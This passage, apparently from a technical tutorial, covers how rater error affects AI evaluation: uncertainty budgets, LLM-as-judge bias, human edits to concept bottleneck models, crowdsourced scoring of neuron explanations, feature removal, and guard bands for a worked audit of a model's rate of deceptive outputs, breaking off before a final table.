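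The budget so far covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of items. Some other sources can be added as standard uncertainties, but for others it is safer to recalculate the result under different assumptions.

| Source | How to enter or bound it | Effect on the 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Count the borderline items and calculate the rate with all of them "present", then with all of them "absent" | If 3% of items are borderline, the true rate varies by 3 points |
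| Reference errors | Recalculate specificity with the doubtful reference labels corrected | If one "absent" reference item really contains the concept, the result is between 0.1 points lower and 1.1 points higher |
| Drift | Estimate specificity from monitoring items judged in the same weeks as the audit, or recalculate with a plausible fall | If specificity has fallen to 0.90, the result is −3.2% |
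| Shared error in a panel | Measure the panel's own error rates, or calculate the result with no sharing and with full sharing | If the 30 answers came from a majority of three raters, the result is between 1.8% and 6.8% |

If every value in the 3-point range for the definition is equally plausible, its standard uncertainty is 3/√12 = 0.9 points. Including this in the original budget raises the total only from 3.3 to 3.4 points. With 1,000 absent reference items, it raises the total from 1.8 to 2.0 points. Clearer wording could reduce the uncertainty from the definition, but testing the rater on more items could not.

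Drift is more serious. With 20 monitoring items a week, the control chart takes 7.5 weeks on average to detect a fall in specificity from 0.94 to 0.90. Such a fall moves the result by 5 points, more than the total uncertainty in the original budget. It moves the result in one direction, so the auditor should show the recalculated figure separately instead of treating the fall as random scatter. A negative result this large would suggest that the old specificity, the new one or both are wrong.

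For a single rater, the correction already accounts for all of that rater's mistakes, whatever their cause. Shared error needs separate treatment only when a tester calculates a panel's error rates from those of its members. For the 30 majority answers, the estimated prevalence is 6.8% if members' errors are assumed to be independent and 4.7% if half of each error rate is assumed to be shared. Testers can avoid choosing between these assumptions by measuring the error rates of the panel as a whole.

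The budget also assumes that the error rates from the reference items apply to the audited ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how this assumption can fail. In its test, language models judged the answers that two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But one of the judges, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

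Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made Gemma appear 33 points less accurate than Qwen, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The interval accounted for uncertainty from both the test questions and the reference items, but not for the possibility that the judge's error rates differed between the models. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 points in Gemma's, which is too wide to be useful but does contain the true difference.

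Checking whether the error rates differ is useful but not always enough. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J between the two models included zero. Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate, but the shared correction for Mistral Large's judgements made Gemma appear 8.9 points less accurate (interval 3.0 to 15.6). So an auditor who has tested a rater on one model's features needs new reference items from the next model before reusing the rater's error rates.

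## When a person's edit improves the model's output and when it makes it worse

When a rater edits a concept bottleneck model, both the rater's corrections and the rater's mistakes affect the output. A tester who has measured the rater's error rates and knows the model's can predict whether the corrections or the mistakes will matter more.

### The override rule

Suppose a rater overwrites the model's value for one concept on a set of items. Let z₁ be the share of outputs that are right when that value is right, and z₀ the share when it is wrong. Overwriting then changes the accuracy of the output by

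(rater's accuracy − model's accuracy) × (z₁ − z₀),

where both accuracies are for this concept on the edited items. The formula assumes that the output depends on whether the value is right, and not on who supplied it.

As long as correct concept values improve the model's output, a rater's edits help on average only if the rater is more accurate than the model on the items edited. The invented rater is right on 93.4% of working photographs. If the model is right on 97.2% of them, letting the rater overwrite the model's value on every one would make the concept less accurate, even though the rater would correct most of the model's mistakes.

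The difference z₁ − z₀ is large when the output depends heavily on the concept and zero when the concept has no effect on it. It can be negative when the model's mistakes cancel out. Suppose the model adds a point for "striped chest" and subtracts one for "crested head", and it wrongly detects both on a bird that has neither. The total is the same as it would be with the correct values, so the output is right. A rater who correctly removes only the stripes lowers the total by a point and may make the output wrong.

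An overall comparison can also hide a group of items on which the rater is clearly better. The table shows an invented model that is right on 97.2% of 1,000 photographs. Its probabilities are well calibrated, and it answers "present" when the probability exceeds 0.5.

| Model's probability of stripes | Photographs | With stripes | Model's mistakes | Rater's expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
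| 0.01 | 800 | 8 | 8 | 48.5 |
| 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 12 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 76 | 4 | 9.4 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **100** | **28** | **66** |

Overwriting every value would raise the number of mistakes from 28 to 66. Overwriting only the 40 values of 0.30 would cut it to about 19.

### Combining the two answers

Overwriting throws away whatever the model knew. The alternative is to treat the rater's answer as evidence and update the model's probability p with it:

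new odds = p/(1 − p) × L.

L is sensitivity/(1 − specificity) = 0.88/0.06 = 14.7 when the answer is "present", and (1 − sensitivity)/specificity = 0.12/0.94 = 0.13 when the answer is "absent". Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because a well-calibrated p already reflects it.

| Model's probability | After "present" | After "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.007 |
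| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.71 |

When the model gives a striped chest a probability of 0.05 and the rater says "present", the chest is still slightly more likely to be plain than striped. Overwriting the model's value with the rater's answer would nonetheless put 1 in every row of the middle column.

The formula also shows when the rater's answer should decide a yes-or-no value. If p is between 0.06 and 0.89, the combined probability falls on the same side of 0.5 as the rater's answer, whichever answer the rater gives. Outside that range, it stays on the same side as p. For a less skilled rater, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.80. Combining therefore gives the same yes-or-no values as letting the rater overrule the model only within the range, which results in about 19 mistakes in the example. Combining also gives a probability,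 which some models can use.

A model trained only on yes-or-no values may handle a probability such as 0.44 badly. One can instead compute the output twice, once with the concept present and once with it absent, and average the results with weights of 0.44 and 0.56. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested a related method, which draws five yes-or-no versions of the concept list at random using the probabilities and averages the outputs. At first this method made more errors than feeding in the probabilities directly, but the gap closed quickly as correct edits were added.

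All of this assumes that the rater and the model make independent errors, meaning that once we know whether a chest is striped, the model's probability doesn't help predict the rater's answer. This assumption fails if the same shadow misleads both, or if the rater has seen the model's value and leaned towards it. Suppose the photographs to which the model gives a probability of 0.30 are full of shadows, and the rater wrongly answers "present" for 20% of the plain chests in them instead of 6%. L falls to 0.88/0.20 = 4.4, and an answer of "present" raises the probability only to 0.65 instead of 0.86.

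The tester can check for this by hiding the model's value and measuring the rater's error rates separately on reference items where the model's confidence is low. In the example, such items make up 4% of the photographs, so a random reference set of 200 would contain about eight, and the tester would have to look for more.

### When the rater is unsure

If raters state their confidence, the formula can give more weight to their more reliable answers. In the invented reliability table, 134 of the 140 "certain" answers were right, as were 14 of the 20 answers given with 60% confidence. If "present" and "absent" answers were equally accurate at each confidence level, the balanced test gives L = 134/6 = 22 for a certain "present" and L = 14/6 = 2.3 for a "present" given with 60% confidence. Starting from a probability of 0.05, the certain answer raises it to 0.54, while the 60% answer raises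 it to 0.11.

Using the measured accuracy matters because people overstate their certainty. A stated 100% means infinite odds, so no evidence from the model could lower it. Collins and colleagues saw this overstatement when they collected CUB-S, a set of probability labels (soft labels) for bird photographs from CUB. Each of 89 people judged two photographs on 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, which gave 4,984 annotations. For each group, participants selected the plausible options and dragged a bar to show how likely each was.

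People overestimated high probabilities and underestimated low ones, compared with the average labels for the species. The researchers suggest that people saved effort by rounding high probabilities up to 100% and leaving unlikely options at zero. Some of the mismatch may come from the species labels, but the researchers also found real mistakes when they checked annotations by hand.

Collins and colleagues then used these labels as edits. Some edits changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one, and others did the reverse. Both happened even when they chose the next concept to edit with a near-ideal procedure that used advance information about how each edit would affect the output. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong, so the results don't show how often edits would do harm in ordinary use.

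Part of the problem was how the models were trained. In simulations with chest x-rays and blended pictures of handwritten digits, models trained on labels with no uncertainty gained much less from uncertain edits. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

An edit's usefulness also depends on how the system spreads the rater's doubt. A rater who says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may be hesitating only between "dagger" and "pointed", and be certain it isn't rounded. Collins and colleagues found that edits could become much less useful if the system spread that doubt over every possible shape.

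### Mistakes in the training labels

Raters' mistakes can also enter much earlier, through the labels from which the model learns. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this by flipping a share of CUB's concept labels at random before training. They then tested how well the model named the species, before and after replacing every predicted concept with its correct value:

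| Training labels flipped | Accuracy without edits | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Even perfect edits couldn't fully repair a model trained on bad labels. An edit changes the concept values but not the weights used to predict the species from them, and those weights were wrong too. With 40% of labels flipped, the most important concepts for one sparrow lost most of their influence, and irrelevant concepts gained influence. In the override formula, z₁ − z₀ had shrunk or changed sign for some concepts.

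About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. With 20% of labels flipped, the model's accuracy was 66% on these concepts and 99% on the others.

In a separate test, Park and colleagues entered deliberately wrong values as edits. A few of these did little harm to models trained on clean labels but much more to models trained on flipped labels. The same rater error rates can therefore be acceptable for one model and harmful for another. The flips in most of these experiments were random and independent, but human mistakes tend to cluster on particular concepts, which can make them more or less damaging.

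### An 80% expert and an 80% language model

Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept. The expert improved the model's accuracy more by making fewer edits. One edit per item raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while editing everything raised it only to 86.0%.

The model classified cartoon robots using seven concepts, such as head shape and whether the robot had knees. Its detector for knees was no better than chance because the pictures were too small. For each robot, the procedure first edited the concept most likely to change the output, which was most often knees. The expert was right about knees 80% of the time and the model 50%. The override rule predicts that the expert will achieve (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 60% of the gain from a perfect edit. The actual share was 4.1 of 7.3 points, or 56%. Further edits replaced values that the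 model mostly judged well with answers that were wrong a fifth of the time, which erased much of the gain.

Skirzyński and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, edit the concepts. It too was right on about 80% of them. Across two versions of the concept list, the simulated expert recovered 42% of the gain from perfect edits, and the language model 11%. With the seven-concept list and one edit per robot, the language model lowered accuracy slightly, to 83.9%.

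The difference came almost entirely from one concept, knees, on which the language model was right only half the time. Replacing the language model's answers on knees with the expert's raised its accuracy after one edit to 88.5%. Replacing the expert's answers on knees with the language model's lowered the expert's accuracy to 84.0%. Swapping the answers on any other one of the seven concepts changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

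To predict the value of a rater's edits, the tester needs the rater's error rates on the concepts the model gets wrong, which may be a small part of the list. The expert here was a random process with the same accuracy on every concept, whereas real experts' accuracy probably varies from one to another.

### Tests with people

Bogani and colleagues tested edits by real people in two experiments with 705 participants. People classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent in one experiment and sorted photographs of sparrows into two species in the other. Each person judged ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly, and participants were randomly assigned different amounts of help. The model used six concepts in each task.

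| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |
| Share of wrong concept values that people edited | 22% | 33% |
| Share of right concept values that people edited | 9% | 5% |
| People who could edit but never did | 36% | 35% |

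People edited wrong values more often than right ones, but their edits could still make the list of concepts worse, because right values are usually more common. In the emails, people edited 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. If a share w of the displayed values is wrong, and each edit flips a value and leaves it flipped, these edits remove more errors than they add only when 0.22w is larger than 0.09(1 − w), which requires at least 29% of the values to be wrong. For the sparrows, where people were more selective, 13% is enough.

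The sparrow task offers some evidence that editing helps. People were right on 88% of the photographs where they edited something and on 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Excluding people who never edited raised accuracy with editable concepts in the sparrow task to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer.

But those comparisons are not random, because people chose whether to edit. Those who did may be more attentive, and they may edit when they can see a bird's markings clearly. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility but doubt that it explains the whole effect, because leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for emails. Comparing people who could edit the concepts with people who could only look at them isolates the effect of editing. In the sparrow task, these two groups differed by one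 percentage point.

The researchers conclude that editing helps when people find the task hard, the concepts are clear and people actually use the feature. This fits the results, but the two tasks differed in several ways. The emails had vaguer concepts and were also more familiar than the sparrows, so the experiments can't separate the effect of clear concepts from that of an unfamiliar task. Bogani and colleagues also checked the labels by hand and chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible, so raters would probably do worse on ordinary photographs.

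Participants gave the final answer themselves, so the accuracy figures measure the person and model together. Someone could make a good edit and ignore the new output, or make a bad edit and learn from it that the output was fragile.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier, much smaller experiments. In one, 12 skin specialists and trainees diagnosed ten images each, and in the other, 104 lay people played Blackjack with a model's advice. Seven of the 12 specialists and trainees edited at least one concept, as did 23 of the 52 Blackjack players who were allowed to. Seeing and editing concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but didn't significantly improve accuracy.

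These experiments could easily have missed a real benefit. With 120 independent diagnoses, an accuracy of around 75% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The actual margin is probably wider, because the diagnoses came from 12 people looking at the same ten images. The Blackjack experiment had only 13 players in each of its eight groups. Bogani and colleagues also object that people had to set yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider, which may have confused them.

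Furby and colleagues classed only 83 of the players' 243 edits as attempts to correct an error. The other 160 included intermediate values and repeated changes to the same concept, which can be a way of seeing how the output responds. Sixty edits ended close to where they had started. An edit made to explore the model isn't a concept judgement, so error rates calculated from all edits would be misleading. The tester should ask for a final answer and count only that.

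### When correct edits make the output worse

Some edits fail even though the rater is right. One cause is leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. For example, a model might give striped chests a score of 0.97 in one species and 0.91 in another, and use the difference to tell the species apart. An edit that replaces both scores with 1 removes that information.

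To detect this, Skirzyński and colleagues had the models "edit" themselves. They rounded each selected score to the model's own yes-or-no answer and entered that as the edit. The model's opinion about the concept stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the replacement itself. The table gives the change in accuracy on the edited robots:

| Model and source of its concepts | Edits with the model's own answers | Edits with correct answers |
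|---|---|---|
| Standard model, the seven true concepts | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| Concept embedding model, the seven true concepts | −16.4 points | +18.0 points |
| Standard design, concepts labelled by a program | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| Standard design, concepts written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |

In the last two rows, editing does about as much harm with correct answers as with the model's own, so rater error can't explain the drop and better raters wouldn't fix it. The researchers attribute the drop to leakage. In these two models, an edit also moves the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, and such extreme inputs may cause some of the loss.

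Editing can still improve the output when the self-edit test shows a drop, as in the second row. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, and replacing that list caused a 16.4-point drop. The gain from correct answers was larger than that drop, so the net effect was positive.

A tester can separate the causes by running the same edits three times, first with the model's own answers, then with the reference answers, then with the rater's. The change from no edits to the first run is the effect of the replacement itself. The change from the first run to the second is the effect of using correct values, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of the rater's mistakes. With the seven true concepts and one edit per robot, accuracy was 91.8% with correct edits and 88.6% with the simulated expert's, so the expert's mistakes lowered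 it by 3.2 points. With the program's labels, accuracy fell from 71.9% without edits to 60.8% with correct edits and 57.6% with the expert's. Here correct edits lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, and the expert's mistakes lowered it by another 3.2.

Real data show the same pattern. For skin images, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. The accuracy of a model trained on a program's labels fell from 69.7% to 60.0% with up to two corrections, and was 68.8% with every concept corrected. For 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model trained on a program's labels from 84.8% to 44.5%, though that result comes from a single training run.

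No edit can supply a concept that is missing from the model's list. One version of the robots' concept list named only the six foot shapes that appeared in training. In the test, 40% of the robots had other shapes, so every foot concept was correctly marked "absent" and the model couldn't tell whether their feet were pointed or flat. Even with every concept corrected, it classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. In another simulation, *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* hid half of the concepts that determined the answer. Correcting all the visible concepts left an error rate of about 13%, compared with zero when none were hidden.

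A concept can also be on the list but have no effect on the output. Because knees appeared in both classes, a designer might plausibly forbid the model from using them as evidence against one class. When Skirzyński and colleagues tried this rule, the weight on knees became zero. Accuracy before editing rose, because the model no longer relied on a detector that was no better than a guess. But correcting every concept now raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, instead of about 8. A team that compared the two models only before editing would have chosen the one that a rater could improve less.

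The last cause is an error in how the system records a rater's correct answer. When a rater marks part of a bird as "not visible", many systems record that part's concepts as absent. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Edits should have changed nothing, but the error rate rose to more than seven times its original level. For instance, a black tern has black wings, and if they are out of view, setting "black wings" to zero gives the model false evidence against the right species. The checklist's rule for "not visible" avoids this problem by leaving the model's value as it is.

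Correctly entering even a visible feature can make the output worse if the model learned from species-level labels. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. The study found that a rater who correctly enters "white" for such a bird can make the model predict the wrong species.

### Choosing which concepts to ask about

Raters have limited time, and the override rule suggests that fewer edits can be better. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* used the CUB dataset to compare several ways of choosing which concepts to correct. Halving the error rate took 43 corrections per photograph when the concepts were chosen at random, but 12 when the model's least certain concepts were corrected first. Giving difficult photographs a larger share of the total edits worked better than giving every photograph the same number.

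Park and colleagues found a similar advantage for correcting the concepts that were least certain. With clean training labels, correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8%, while correcting the ten least certain raised it to 87.0%.

All these corrections were right by design. When raters can make mistakes, their accuracy matters as well as the model's uncertainty, since the concepts that are hard for the model may be hard for the rater too. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the striped chests and 75% of the rufous bellies it is uncertain about, and a rater is right on 99% of the chests and 83% of the bellies. Choosing by uncertainty alone would mean asking the rater about bellies, which adds 8 points of accuracy. Asking about chests adds 19 points, so it is the better choice if the two concepts affect the output equally.

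### Learning when to defer

A model can also learn from past answers when a particular rater is worth asking. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the model an extra option for each concept and for the final answer, which is to defer to a person. The training goal counts these costs:

- If the model answers, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
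- If it defers, the cost is λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong.

The number λ is the price of a person's time. To keep the expected cost low, the model should defer only when

probability that the model is wrong > probability that the person is wrong + λ.

This is the override rule applied to one item at a time, with a penalty λ for asking. For a photograph with a 0.30 probability of stripes, the model's risk of error is 30% and the invented rater's is 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.06 = 7.8%, so asking is worthwhile if λ is below 0.22. At a probability of 0.05, the risks are 5% and 6.3%, so asking isn't worthwhile even with no penalty. In practice, the model can't directly minimise the combined loss from errors and asking, so Pugnana and colleagues trained it on a smoother function and proved that, under certain conditions, minimising that function also minimises the original loss.

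*DeCoDe* (2025) points out that many deferral methods treat the person as a safe fallback, although people differ in expertise and in how well they know the task. Using CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated a person who always knew the species but made mistakes on the concepts, based on the doubts that the original annotators had recorded. Once deferring carried a substantial penalty, a model that could defer to this person on both concepts and species did no better than one that could defer only on species.

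That result supports caution about asking, but it doesn't mean that real people's concept edits are useless. The simulated person's mistakes came from coarse marks such as "probably", and a rater who makes fewer errors on the concepts that the model finds hard could still help. In one sparrow photograph, the model deferred to the simulated person on five of its 112 concepts. Some of the answers were wrong, but together they still changed the predicted species from wrong to right, though one photograph doesn't show how often this happens.

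The method also needs training items with both correct answers and the person's own answers. It assumes that one person answers every question, that each question takes the same amount of their time, and that the concepts are independent. If the rater's answers drift or someone else takes over, the model's learned rule for when to defer may no longer be right. The odds formula for combining answers is easier to update after such a change, because the tester only has to remeasure sensitivity and specificity for each concept.

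## Reaching an audit verdict from fallible judgements

A wrong judgement about a feature can change what an auditor concludes about a whole model, whereas a bad edit spoils one output. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 features represent deception, and an auditor with the invented rater's error rates tries to list them. As in the example of the 1,000 bird photographs, the list will wrongly include 54 features and leave out 12 that do represent deception.

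The misnamed features can make an honest model look deceptive, for example if one of them responds to fiction. The 12 missing features stay in the model unmonitored. If the auditor removes everything on the list, the model also loses 54 features that it may need for other tasks.

Even a correct name can mislead an auditor. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues separate two claims that people make when they name a neuron: that it is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept, and that it plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. Auditors rely on the first claim when they monitor a feature and on the second when they remove it.

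### Testing names on the whole activation range

Earlier crowdsourced studies tested names only on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, which can mislead, as with the invented "apology" feature. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead tested names for features of image models on the whole activation range. If a is how active the feature is on an image, and c is 1 if the image shows the named concept and 0 if it doesn't, the measure is the correlation

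ρ = average over all images of [(a − mean of a)/σₐ] × [(c − mean of c)/σ_c],

where each σ is a standard deviation. They chose it because it passes the sanity checks that Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) had proposed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

The network supplies a for every image at almost no cost, but people have to supply c. Having three raters label the whole image set would cost about $600 per name.

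Raters also make mistakes. To measure how often, the researchers used five features with clear concepts, such as "lizard". Nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged each of 300 images, and 13% of their answers differed from the data set's labels. Some of those differences may come from mistakes in the labels. Others may come from haste, since the researchers estimated that a task of 15 images took about 15 seconds.

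An error rate of 13% is far too high for a rare concept. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images. A rater with this error rate would correctly say "present" for about 44 of the 50 and wrongly say it for about 6,500 of the others, so fewer than 1% of the "present" answers would be right. If a feature responded equally strongly to exactly those 50 images and to nothing else, its correlation with its name should be 1, but it would be 0.07 when calculated from this rater's answers.

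### Choosing images and combining answers

Rare concepts also cause trouble for sampling. In the same example, 91% of random samples of 90 images would contain none of the 50 that show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which works as follows:

1. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, guesses whether each image shows the concept.
2. A program draws images at random, but favours those for which the activation and SigLIP's guess are both far from their averages.
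3. In the calculation, each image counts for less the more the program favoured it.

If the program draws each of the 50 images 300 times as often as a plain random sample would, about 27 of the 90 images will show the concept, and each of those will count 1/300 as much. In the researchers' tests, importance sampling matched the accuracy of random sampling with about 30 times fewer images. *Beyond Top Activations*, the version of the paper published in 2026, reports about 13 times fewer.

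This doesn't remove the false positives. Each of the other 63 images in the example counts about 1.4 times as much as it would in a random sample, so one wrong "present" judgement outweighs more than 400 correct ones. The concept also appears in 30% of the images raters see instead of 0.1%, which may change how readily they judge it present.

To deal with raters' mistakes, Oikarinen and colleagues applied Bayes' rule, as in the odds formula for edits, but with one error rate η for all raters. If p is the starting probability and k of m raters say "present", then

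odds that the concept is present = p/(1 − p) × [(1 − η)/η]^(2k − m).

With η = 0.13, each "present" answer multiplies the odds by 6.7 and each "absent" answer divides them by 6.7. If p is 0.01, two "present" answers raise the probability only to 0.31. If p is 0.5, the same two answers raise it to 0.98. A majority vote would record the concept as certainly present in both cases.

When p came from SigLIP's predictions, this method needed about a fifth as many ratings as majority voting or averaging to reach the same accuracy. When p was 0.01 for every image, it did only about as well as majority voting. Most of the reduction in ratings therefore came from combining SigLIP's predictions with the human ratings.

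The researchers then compared five ways of naming features, using 100 features from each of two image models. Two raters judged 90 images for each name, at a cost of 72 cents. The whole study cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two techniques. The best method, Linear Explanations, itself uses SigLIP to choose names. Its correlations on the two models were 0.03 and 0.05 higher than the runner-up's with SigLIP's guesses as p, but only 0.02 and 0.03 higher with p fixed. SigLIP's mistakes may therefore have favoured a method that shares them, although Linear Explanations came first either way.

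Even the winning names had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the features' activations. Raters' mistakes probably explain some of the shortfall, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a name from a good automatic method describes most of what a feature does.

### One error rate for everyone

The formula assumes that every rater makes mistakes at the same rate on every image, whether the concept is present or absent. Two kinds of rater could both average 13% errors on a balanced test, with one kind missing 25% of present concepts and giving false alarms on 1% of absent ones, and the other missing 1% and giving false alarms on 25%. If the concept has a 0.01 probability of being present, two "present" answers from raters of the first kind should raise that probability to 0.98, and two from the second kind should raise it to 0.14. The formula gives 0.31 for both.

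The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. One task in the study asked workers to select images of a "ground beetle" and told them to search the web if they didn't know the term. Two people who can't tell one beetle from another tend to make the same mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that the workers weren't experts and that their judgements may favour simple names over ones that need specialist knowledge. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) adds a study of the error model. An auditor with reference items can measure sensitivity and specificity for each concept instead of assuming a uniform error rate.

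### A person chooses which features to remove

A correlation between a name and a feature's activations can't show what removing the feature will do. Marks and colleagues tested removal directly in their experiment on professors and nurses, where a person judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant to profession and removed them. Their procedure, called SHIFT, has an optional last step of retraining the classifier on the same data.

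SHIFT is attractive because it doesn't need labelled examples in which the unwanted signal predicts the wrong answer, such as biographies of male nurses. Marks and colleagues used such examples only to check the result. The lowest accuracy for any of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses) rose from 24.4% to 76.0% after the person removed 55 features, and to 89.0% after retraining. Removing the 55 features with the largest measured effect on the gender signal raised it only to 62.9%.

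The comparison between the two sets of removals is a weaker test than it looks. Both sets came from the same 67 features, so they had to share at least 43, and a random choice of 55 would share about 45 with either set on average. The person's judgement lay in choosing which 12 features to keep. A random choice would probably have done worse, because it would have removed most of the features that carry information about profession, but Marks and colleagues report neither a random baseline nor a second person's choices.

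They also knew that gender was the unwanted signal, because they had built the training data themselves. An auditor may not have that advantage.

If 55 of the 67 features really were irrelevant, a person with the invented rater's error rates would on average leave 6.6 of them in the model and remove 0.7 of the 12 useful ones. Retraining can hide the mistake of removing a useful feature, because the classifier learns to rely more on the useful features that remain. It doesn't reveal which irrelevant features the person missed.

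Some of those misses may be systematic. Crowdworkers who described features for Marks and colleagues often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. Someone with the same habit might see a feature that responds to "she" in texts about hospitals, call it a nursing feature and keep it.

### Replacing the person, and testing the choice

Several later studies took the person out of SHIFT. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, trains a separate classifier to detect the unwanted signal and removes the features that contribute most to it. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) use this automated version too. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that the removals achieve:

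score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data − original accuracy).

By this formula, the 55 human choices in SHIFT would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The automated test is useful for comparing autoencoders, but it can't show whether a person would choose well. It also needs labels for the unwanted signal, which SHIFT was designed to do without.

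*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares features chosen by an automatic procedure with random ones. Removing nine features that the procedure had linked to a task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. An auditor could better test a person's choice of features by making the same comparison, then restoring the removed features one at a time to look for individual mistakes.

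*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds a check for collateral damage. It removes features that are more active on images with an unwanted signal, and sets the removal threshold to help the worst-served group without excessive harm to other groups.

A judgement about one autoencoder's features may not apply to another's. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders on the same image models from different random starting points and matched features across them that pointed in similar directions. Depending on the setting, removing a feature's match had nearly the same effect as removing the feature itself in only 12% to 70% of pairs. An auditor therefore needs to retest an approved list of removals after the autoencoder is retrained.

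### Simple acceptance and guard bands

Many audits end by comparing a rate, such as the share of a model's outputs that are deceptive, with a limit. JCGM's 2012 guide to conformity assessment (checking whether something meets a requirement) covers such decisions. It distinguishes the permitted limit on the true value from the acceptance limit on the measured value.

Under simple acceptance, the two limits are the same, so an item passes if its measured value is within the permitted limit. If the value is very close to the limit, the decision has up to a 50% chance of being wrong. Users of this rule therefore usually require the measurement to be fairly precise. In legal metrology, for instance, an inspector may need to know an instrument's error to within a third of the largest permitted error.

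A guard band is a safety margin between the two limits, often twice as wide as the standard uncertainty. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit.

The margin can also go the other way when someone wants clear evidence before acting. In JCGM's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% to enforce a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only at a reading of about 107 km/h or more.

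Each kind of margin reduces the risk of either false acceptance (passing an item that breaks the limit) or false rejection (failing one that meets it), and increases the other risk. JCGM gives the example of a factory where 10 of every 100 resistors are out of tolerance. After an inspection with narrow guard bands, 1 of the 84 accepted resistors is faulty, but 7 of the 16 rejected ones are good.

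### A 5% limit and an estimate of 1.8%

In the invented audit, the rater marked the concept as present in 30 of 400 outputs, or 7.5%. Correcting for the rater's error rates gave a prevalence of 1.8%. Suppose the concept is deception and the limit is 5% of outputs. The uncorrected share is above the limit, but JCGM's rules assume that the auditor has already corrected for known errors.

The 1.8% estimate would pass under simple acceptance. To keep the risk of false acceptance to about 5%, the auditor can instead require the one-sided 95% upper bound to be below the limit. This bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard uncertainties, so the guard band is 1.645 standard uncertainties wide.

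| Absent reference items | Standard uncertainty | Upper bound | Acceptance limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 points | 7.2% | −0.4% | Can't pass |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | 4.9% | 2.0% | Pass |

With 100 absent reference items, the acceptance limit is below zero. If the rater had called only 24 outputs "present", the estimate would have been exactly zero, but the upper bound would still have been 5.3%. The auditor could have calculated this before judging any outputs.

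The audit is inconclusive. To show that the model breaks the limit, the auditor would need a lower bound above 5%, and the estimate is far below that. The obvious next step is to test the rater on more absent items.

With 1,000 absent items, the model passes narrowly. It would fail if the rater had called 31 outputs "present" instead of 30, because the upper bound would be 5.2%. It would also fail with 30 if the guard band were two standard uncertainties, because the bound would then be 5.5%.

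The next table gives the approximate chance that models with different true rates would pass, using 1,000 absent reference items:

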